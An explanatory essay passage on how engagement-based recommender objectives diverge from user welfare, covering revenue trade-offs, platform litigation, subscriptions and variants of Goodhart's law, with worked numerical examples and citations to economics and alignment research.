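A change that lowers a company's revenue this quarter can raise its revenue over two years. Suppose a search service with a steady number of users earns $100 million a quarter. It adopts a metric that rewards answering questions in fewer searches. Revenue per user falls by 4% at once, but people find the service more useful, so the number of users grows by 1.5% a quarter. Revenue in quarter k is then $96 million × 1.015ᵏ⁻¹.

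| Quarter | Old metric | New metric | New metric's total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 96.0 | −4.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 97.4 | −6.6 |
| 4 | 100 | 100.4 | −7.3 |
| 6 | 100 | 103.4 | −2.0 |
| 7 | 100 | 105.0 | +3.0 |
| 8 | 100 | 106.5 | +9.6 |

The new metric earns more per quarter from the fourth quarter onwards, but the company doesn't recover its losses until the seventh. An executive trying to maximize revenue would reject the change if they were in Dischler's position, but accept it if they were judged on two years' results.

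The result also depends on the rate of user growth, which the company can't know in advance. If users grew by 1% a quarter instead of 1.5%, the new metric would bring in about $795 million over the two years, less than the $800 million from the old one. A two-week test would easily detect the 4% loss but could hardly distinguish between those two growth rates. To choose the metric that maximizes revenue, managers therefore also need a time horizon and a forecast of how users will respond.

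*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service. For 21 months, Pandora played different numbers of advertisements to nine groups of listeners, with more than twice as many for the highest group as for the lowest. People who heard more advertisements listened for fewer hours and were more likely to stop altogether. The effect was about three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found, so a company relying on the shorter test would have played too many advertisements even for its own financial interests.

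Pandora's listeners could easily switch to another service. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, the court noted an internal study finding that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Where competition is that weak, users may not reward a better product either, in which case the new metric in the example would lose $4 million every quarter. But a company that can make its product worse without losing revenue can also afford to make it better. Weak competition removes some of the financial reasons for serving users well, along with much of the pressure that is supposed to dictate the owner's choice.

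### What a less toxic feed costs

Researchers have also tried to measure what a company would lose by showing people less harmful material. The largest estimate comes from *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports an experiment on a platform in India that the paper calls TipTop. For a month in early 2023, the platform showed some users randomly selected posts instead of personalized ones. These users saw 27% fewer toxic posts, about 5 fewer than the comparison group's 19, and spent 35% less time on the platform, about 2.5 hours less over the month.

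TipTop charged advertisers 0.55 rupees per 1,000 impressions. If a user saw one advertisement a minute (an invented rate), 2.5 hours would be worth about 0.08 rupees. That is little per person, but it is more than a third of the revenue from such a user, and few companies would accept losing that share across the whole platform.

This experiment greatly overstates how much time on the platform is lost by reducing toxicity, because random selection also removes all the benefits of personalization. Most of the lost time probably came from showing people posts that didn't interest them. Reducing toxicity also helped less than it seemed to, because these users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw.

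In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic material from some volunteers on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those volunteers spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and their own posts became less toxic. The researchers concluded that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement.

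Other results are more encouraging. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent on X when they moved hostile posts down the feed, and time on X rose under the five ranking methods that Stray and colleagues tested. The loss of engagement seems to depend on the platform and on what replaces the toxic posts. In the studies that targeted those posts, it was well below TipTop's 35%, so an owner willing to lose a few per cent could make at least some improvements.

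### Advertisers who object

These experiments measured time and impressions but not ad prices. If a cleaner feed reduces viewing by 3% but advertisers will pay 4% more per impression to appear in it, revenue rises by almost 1% (0.97 × 1.04 ≈ 1.009). Advertisers' interests can therefore give an owner a reason not to maximize attention.

Boycotts are the most visible form of this pressure. In 2017, large advertisers boycotted YouTube after finding their advertisements beside extremist videos, and the boycott probably strengthened the case inside the company for "quality watch time".

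By contrast, when more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in July 2020 to protest its handling of hate speech, its revenue for that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook had millions of small advertisers, many of whom had no good alternative for finding customers. A boycott may also change moderation, or where advertisements appear, without changing the objective. Advertisers mostly object to particular content, so a feed of harmless videos that people later regret watching would suit them well.

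In July 2023, Elon Musk said that Twitter's advertising revenue had fallen by about half. A company with ordinary shareholders might well have fired its chief executive over such a loss, but Musk kept control and went on changing the platform as he wished. His case is strong evidence that advertising revenue doesn't always dictate the objective, but few owners could finance that kind of drop in revenue, and his changes were not obviously better for users.

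### Time-spent targets in court

Lawsuits over harm to young people have made some of Meta's and YouTube's internal targets public. In the Los Angeles trial of the two companies in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyers showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase the time users spent by double-digit percentages, Island Times reports. Another document described a goal to increase the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13, according to OPB's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta’s strategy to target ‘teens’ and ‘tweens’* (2026).

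Zuckerberg replied that Meta had since changed its approach. In a deposition for a separate New Mexico case, quoted by Fortune (2026), he agreed that time spent had been a major goal but said the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that he told the court he had decided against giving teams specific goals for time, because people will do more of something valuable anyway.

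Later documents make the change look less complete. According to the Daily Journal, internal "milestones" projected that daily use of Instagram would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable. California Insider reports that Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, said in a 2022 performance review that his main goal was to keep the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens".

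Zuckerberg's account may be accurate, because a milestone isn't necessarily a target that teams must meet. But a manager who describes his success in minutes gives his staff a reason to increase them. Zuckerberg also gave a reason for watching time spent, which he said is one of the few ways a company can measure its progress against rivals.

The Star reports that when Goodrow testified about YouTube's billion-hour goal, the plaintiff's lawyer showed him documents that made viewer engagement a priority and pointed out that his pay rose with the company's share price. Such pay gives managers a personal stake in revenue even if they never see an advertising target.

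The jury faulted both companies for failing to warn of the risks. On 25 March, it awarded $6 million: $3 million in compensation, $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 in punitive damages against YouTube (Mealey's, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child-safety case (TheWrap, *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*).

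Meta said it respectfully disagreed with the Los Angeles verdict. A Google spokesperson said the case misunderstood YouTube, which he called a "responsibly built streaming platform", according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. Meta appealed in July, challenging the finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

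A larger case opened in California that August. A lawyer for more than two dozen states told a federal jury that Meta had put profits ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices best in class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*. On 26 August Meta agreed to settle the claims of 47 states and to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts the cost at $17 billion, while Clausen and Fernandez (2026) report a slightly lower maximum in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. The settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether the states were right about Meta's motives.

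At its 2024 revenue, Meta takes in $6 million in about 20 minutes, so the Los Angeles award alone would not change its calculations. But the settlement is about a tenth of that year's revenue. Once harm to users can cost that much, a company that cares only about money has to weigh the extra time users spend on its platform against the likely legal bill. Lawmakers and courts can therefore change which objective is most profitable.

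### Whether subscriptions lead to a different objective

Many critics of advertising propose that users pay for platforms directly. In a simple model, a platform funded by advertising earns a fixed amount for each hour a user spends on it, while a platform funded by subscriptions earns a fixed fee from a user only if the service is worth at least that much to her.

Suppose a company can build either of two feeds. A user would spend 30 hours a month on the first, which is worth $8 to her because she regrets much of that time. She would spend 20 hours a month on the second, which is worth $12 to her. If advertising earns $0.40 an hour, the first feed brings in $12 a month and the second $8, so the company would build the first. If the company instead charges a $10 monthly subscription, it would build the second, because she would pay for that feed but cancel the first.

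Spence and Owen analysed a similar problem in *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare* (1977). A channel funded by advertising earns as much from a viewer who barely cares about a programme as from one who loves it, while a channel that charges viewers can earn more from those with strong preferences.

The difference between subscription and advertising companies can disappear, however. If the feeds were worth $15 and $18 to the user, she would pay the $10 subscription for either, and the subscription company would have little reason to build the better one unless it planned to raise its price or feared a competitor. The company also can't observe what a feed is worth to her, so it may use the hours she spends on it as a proxy, just as an advertising company does.

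Netflix can judge a change to its recommender by cancellations, which an advertising platform without subscribers can't do, but it still relies heavily on viewing as a proxy. Its business model has affected how it judges the recommender more than what the recommender learns to predict.

Subscriptions may also be hard to sell where people are used to a free service. Neeva, an ad-free search engine founded by a former head of Google's advertising business, closed to consumers in 2023. One failure proves little about the subscription model, and Neeva faced an obstacle unrelated to its objective. AdExchanger reports that the judge in the antitrust case against Google found the company to be a monopolist in general search.

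A company that offers both a free plan with advertisements and a paid plan without them has mixed incentives, because it can profit from making the free plan a little worse. In Pandora's experiment, listeners who heard more advertisements were also more likely to buy the version without them.

### How tight the limit is

The emails and the trials fit the claim that revenue limits the choice of objective much better than the claim that revenue dictates it. Google's search and advertising teams shared the same revenue but wanted different metrics, and they would have had little to argue about if revenue had settled the choice. The search team's objections had some effect, since Google replaced the metric Gomes disliked.

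The limit is tighter at some times than at others. Google's finance staff pressed for a precise number of extra users only when revenue fell behind its forecast, and Thakur suspected that "the free ride is ending". In a good year, the search team might have made the same argument unchallenged. The limit is also tighter for managers than for owners, since Dischler had to make up a quarter's revenue shortfall, while shareholders cannot vote Zuckerberg out.

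Revenue also affects which proposals have to be justified. YouTube's team had to calculate how much watch time it would give up for better videos, and Facebook's integrity team had to avoid a material loss of MSI, but neither company appears to have asked for a similar estimate of the harm from leaving the objective alone. An owner who would accept a small loss for a better product may therefore never see the proposal, because someone lower in the company has already rejected it.

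## Why a measured proxy parts from the intended outcome

A proxy can drift even without revenue pressure. An owner who ignored money and wanted only to serve users would still have to choose something to measure, and that measure could diverge from what the owner wanted. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Several mechanisms can cause the collapse, and they call for different remedies.

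### Selecting for error

A recommender that picks the items with the highest scores also tends to pick items whose scores are too high. Suppose that

proxy = value + error

where value and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an item scores u, its value and error add up to u. Both vary equally, so on average each supplies half, and the item's expected value is u/2. More generally,

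expected value = u × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

Among 1,000 candidates, the top score averages about 4.6, of which 2.3 is the item's expected value and 2.3 is error. The most valuable candidate would be worth about 3.2, so the recommender achieves about 70% of the value a perfect one would. YouTube's predictions of survey ratings have this weakness.

Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) calls this effect regressional and says it "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. It is fairly harmless, though, since the top-scoring item is still the best choice available. *Embedded Agency* suggests correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. The correction changes the order only if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, if a new video scores 4 with an error variance of 1, its expected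 value is 2. An older video that scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 3 / 1.25 = 2.4, so it should rank higher.

The calculation changes if errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a bell curve. As a rough approximation, suppose a fault adds 10 points to the score of one item in 1,000. An item that scores 4 almost certainly doesn't have the fault, so its expected value is still 2. An item that scores 10 almost certainly does, so its expected value is 0, the average for all items.

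| Number of candidates | Expected value of top item, ordinary errors | Expected value of top item, with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

A wider search always finds something better when the scores have only ordinary errors, but with the fault, searching 1,000 candidates gives a worse result than searching 100, because the larger set usually contains a faulty score. Facebook's uncapped ranking scores had the kind of tail that creates this risk.

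*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general version. The paper is mainly about training AI models with an imperfect reward, but it also covers selecting whatever scores highest. If errors are heavy-tailed, the proxy can rise without limit while value barely changes. If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, value can keep rising too. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. It proves that the tail of the error determines which form applies.

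Independence is a doubtful assumption for recommenders, since a lurid thumbnail can raise a video's predicted clicks while lowering its value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that does not assume independence.

### When the old relationship stops holding

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three further variants, in which the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes.

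The extremal variant occurs when optimization moves a system outside the range where people observed the relationship between the proxy and the outcome. A simple formula may fit ordinary cases well but extreme ones badly. Or the relationship itself may change past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. TikTok's engineers had a similar worry about feeds full of one type of video.

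In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Netflix's Ratings Wizard could inflate the number of ratings in a similar way. This can happen even to someone who understands the system perfectly. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, measurements may correctly identify a windy site for a wind farm, but building many windmills there changes the wind.

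The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own, such as publishers.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is a good one. In the bell-curve example, the relationship between score and outcome doesn't collapse, because the expected outcome for a score of u is u/2 however hard the recommender selects. An owner can correct for that once, whereas the other variants require the owner to keep checking whether the relationship still holds.

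### Goods that the objective leaves out

A proxy can also measure one good thing accurately and omit others. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem in employment. It argues that many employers pay fixed wages, even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses, because a bonus for one task draws workers' attention away from their other tasks. If the tasks compete for a worker's attention and the worker will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, the best bonus may be zero.

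Suppose a teacher will work ten hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how she divides them. The benefit to the school is

√(hours spent on exam skills × hours spent on curiosity)

If she splits her time evenly, the benefit is √(5 × 5) = 5. Any bonus for exam results, however small, gives her a reason to spend all ten hours on exam skills, and the benefit falls to √(10 × 0) = 0. The result is this extreme only because she is completely indifferent between the tasks. If she disliked splitting her time unevenly, a small bonus would shift only some of her hours to exam skills.

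A feed has a limited number of places, so a recommender has to make trade-offs. Facebook's formula, for example, rewarded comments but not civility. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when software keeps optimizing such an incomplete objective. In its model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world but can put only J of them (J < L) into the objective.

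One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the attributes' squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The numbers below are invented and show one path through this model, starting from a feed with plenty of diversity and well-being.

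| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first, because the feed had too little of the measured goods. Further optimization reduces the omitted goods by more than it increases the measured ones. The last 0.14-point gain on the objective lowers total value by 1.86 points.

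Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually push total value below any given level. The theorem requires that more of each attribute is better but uses more of a shared resource, and that the optimizer eventually pushes the objective as high as it can go. It also requires that moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to bring total value below the given level. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so total value stops falling at 14.14, which is worse than the starting point but not catastrophic. How closely a real platform resembles the theorem depends on whether anything, such as the law or a moderation policy, limits how far the omitted attributes can fall.

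The two papers lead to different advice. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, Holmstrom advised against incentives for competing tasks and said that low or no incentives might be best where a task is hard to measure. A recommender has to rank by something, so the nearest equivalent is to give less weight to whatever competes with the unmeasured good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend preventing the optimizer from affecting attributes the objective leaves out, revising the objective regularly, or both.

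### Conflicting preferences within one user

Even a complete record of what a user chooses may not reveal what she wants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a platform that cares only about its users' welfare can still misjudge what they want.

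The model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive side carries her straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. An item is worth v on average to the reflective side for as long as it remains interested, and after each item there is a probability q that it still is. Doing something else instead would be worth W per item. This gives

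expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each gives her value v and takes time worth W to her, so she gains v − W from each. She then stays for another p/(1 − p) items, which give her nothing and still take time worth W each. If she expects a visit to leave her worse off, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants five items. The platform makes its content more "moreish", the paper's term for a higher p.

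| p | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees her visits get longer until she suddenly quits. In this example, the value of p that produces the longest visits leaves her with no benefit. The platform could instead have raised her visits to nine items by offering content that held her reflective interest for longer (q = 8/9, p = 0), and her welfare would have been 18 instead of 6. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session length. Goodrow's late nights of random YouTube videos are a familiar example of a high p.

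Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. If each item is worth less, a user may need more of them to get what she came for, as in YouTube's boxing search. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the most engaging content is either more moreish or less valuable per item and slower to satisfy the user. Engagement is a good proxy when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Eliminating moreishness would be a mistake, because compelling items may also be more enjoyable on reflection.

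Surveys can help a platform work out which situation it is in. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. A platform can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. In the row where p is 0.8, the gap is four items. But minimizing that gap is a poor objective, because it is also zero for people who never open the app.

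The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, a judgement about welfare that some users might dispute. It also assumes that she correctly anticipates her own weakness. If she underestimated it, she might keep returning to an app that made her worse off, and the platform wouldn't have her sudden departure as a warning.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults who used social media were more satisfied with feeds they had curated themselves than with one that maximized engagement, which one participant called "more about shock value and entertainment". But people may like a feed partly because they made it, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

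### Creators adapt, and tastes change

The calculation about selecting for error assumed that errors were random, but creators can also produce them on purpose. Suppose a day's work can raise a video's value by 1 point or the error in its score by 2, for example by making the thumbnail more misleading. Creators who care only about reach will choose the thumbnail because it raises the score more. A score of 4 used to mean an expected value of 2, but if 2 of those points come from the new thumbnail, the expected value is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so estimates based on older videos will be too high.

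Manheim and Garrabrant connect this behaviour with the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. BuzzFeed described the same kind of pressure when it complained about divisive posts. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) concludes that news outlets have a stronger incentive to sensationalize when they recruit readers through social media. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan notes that American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

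Users change as well, partly because of what the recommender has shown them. The economist Samsun Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, explains a mathematical model published in 2026. The model assumes that people enjoy a style more as they get to know it, up to a peak, and then tire of it. Low engagement may therefore mean either that a song is bad or that the listener hasn't heard enough of its genre. Knight suggests that a recommender in 1978 would have tested early hip-hop on fans of disco and funk, measured little engagement, and dropped it.

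In an invented example, a listener's monthly enjoyment of a familiar style falls from 5 to 4, 3 and 2 over four months, while their enjoyment of a new style would rise from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. The familiar style leads by 5 to 2 after one month. Total enjoyment is equal after three months, at 12 each, and the new style leads by 20 to 14 after four. A one-month test would choose the familiar style even if all its predictions were accurate.

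A recommender in Knight's model can fail because it plans only for the short term, even if it accounts correctly for the effects of familiarity. It can also fail by treating engagement as a fixed sign of quality, when its own past recommendations affected that engagement. It then reaches what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which its predictions are correct as long as it keeps behaving the same way. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a case in which the system alternates between a good item that the user is sick of and a mediocre one, and never learns that resting the good item would restore the user's enjoyment.

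Knight also ran 1,000 simulated trials. Too much random error in the predictions made users worse off, but a moderate amount improved their welfare over the long run, because it occasionally exposed them to unfamiliar styles and gave them a break from their favourites.

Knight didn't test this theoretical model on real listeners. The assumption about familiarity has some support. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper on music listening, cites a review in which 50 of 57 studies fitted this rise and fall or one part of it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a study that found only a rise would count as a fit.

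Platforms can also add variety without making their predictions worse. *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) presents a system that learns how soon each user tires of each item and spaces out the repeats. It lengthened sessions in an evaluation on data from a commercial service. *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a new Spotify system raised discovery of new podcasts by up to 14.3% in live tests, although the tests didn't examine whether listeners had been growing bored.

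### When correction can keep pace

One way owners can limit drift is to use more than one metric. If the recommender averages two proxies with independent errors, the expected value of the top item among 1,000 rises from 2.3 to 2.6. The second proxy adds nothing if it has the same errors as the first, so a prediction of survey answers based mostly on watch time is a poor check on watch time.

Guardrails follow Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to protect the attributes that the objective omits. If those attributes stay constant, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. But in their example, a guardrail that held diversity and well-being at 7 would have blocked all improvement, because the feed could improve only by lowering at least one of them. A guardrail that let them fall to 5 would have allowed the best outcome. The owner still has to decide how much of each to give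 up.

Weaker optimization helps when large errors are common. The recommender with the rare fault did better with 100 candidates than with 1,000, and capping or checking extreme scores would also have helped. With ordinary errors, a narrower search finds worse items, so the owner needs to know something about the errors before narrowing it.

Regular revision can work even when no single objective is adequate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value will keep improving if the owner repeatedly rebuilds the objective from the attributes that matter most at the time. They rank attributes by sensitivity:

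sensitivity = (extra value from a little more of the attribute) / (extra use of the shared resource)

In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 1/2, while diversity and well-being each have 1/14, so the designers chose the right objective for that point. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the owner should stop optimizing that objective. If the owner continues past that point, diversity and well-being matter more and should replace revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

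The proof has demanding conditions. The owner must see the current state well enough to rank the attributes. The optimizer must reduce an omitted attribute only when doing so raises a measured one. The feed must change little between reviews, and the owner must still be able to alter the objective or switch the system off.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality each rise by 1 point a month from the starting point in the table. Total value at the end of each month is then 17.6, 18.8, 19.7, 20.0, 19.5 and 16.0. If the owner reviews the objective after five months, total value is only half a point below its peak, but a month later the entire gain is gone. If the optimizer worked twice as fast, the entire gain would be gone after three months, so the owner would have to review the objective twice as often.

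Owners usually omit an attribute because they can't measure it well, so the need to see the current state is a serious difficulty. But revision requires less precision than ranking. A recommender needs a score for every item, while an owner deciding whether well-being has become too scarce may need only a rough comparison, which occasional surveys or interviews could provide.

Owners are therefore best able to correct a proxy in time when its effects appear quickly and they have agreed to count them. Netflix, for example, can reject a faulty reward after one test. Correction comes too late when the harm takes longer to appear than the interval between reviews, as with Knight's changing tastes, or when creators learn each new formula before the owner has seen the results of the last one. Correction can also fail after someone has found the fault, if the company judges the replacement by the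 old proxy, as Facebook did when it refused to accept a material loss of MSI. Automated tuning makes the timing harder because it speeds up the optimizer, while users take just as long to discover that they regret the time they spent.
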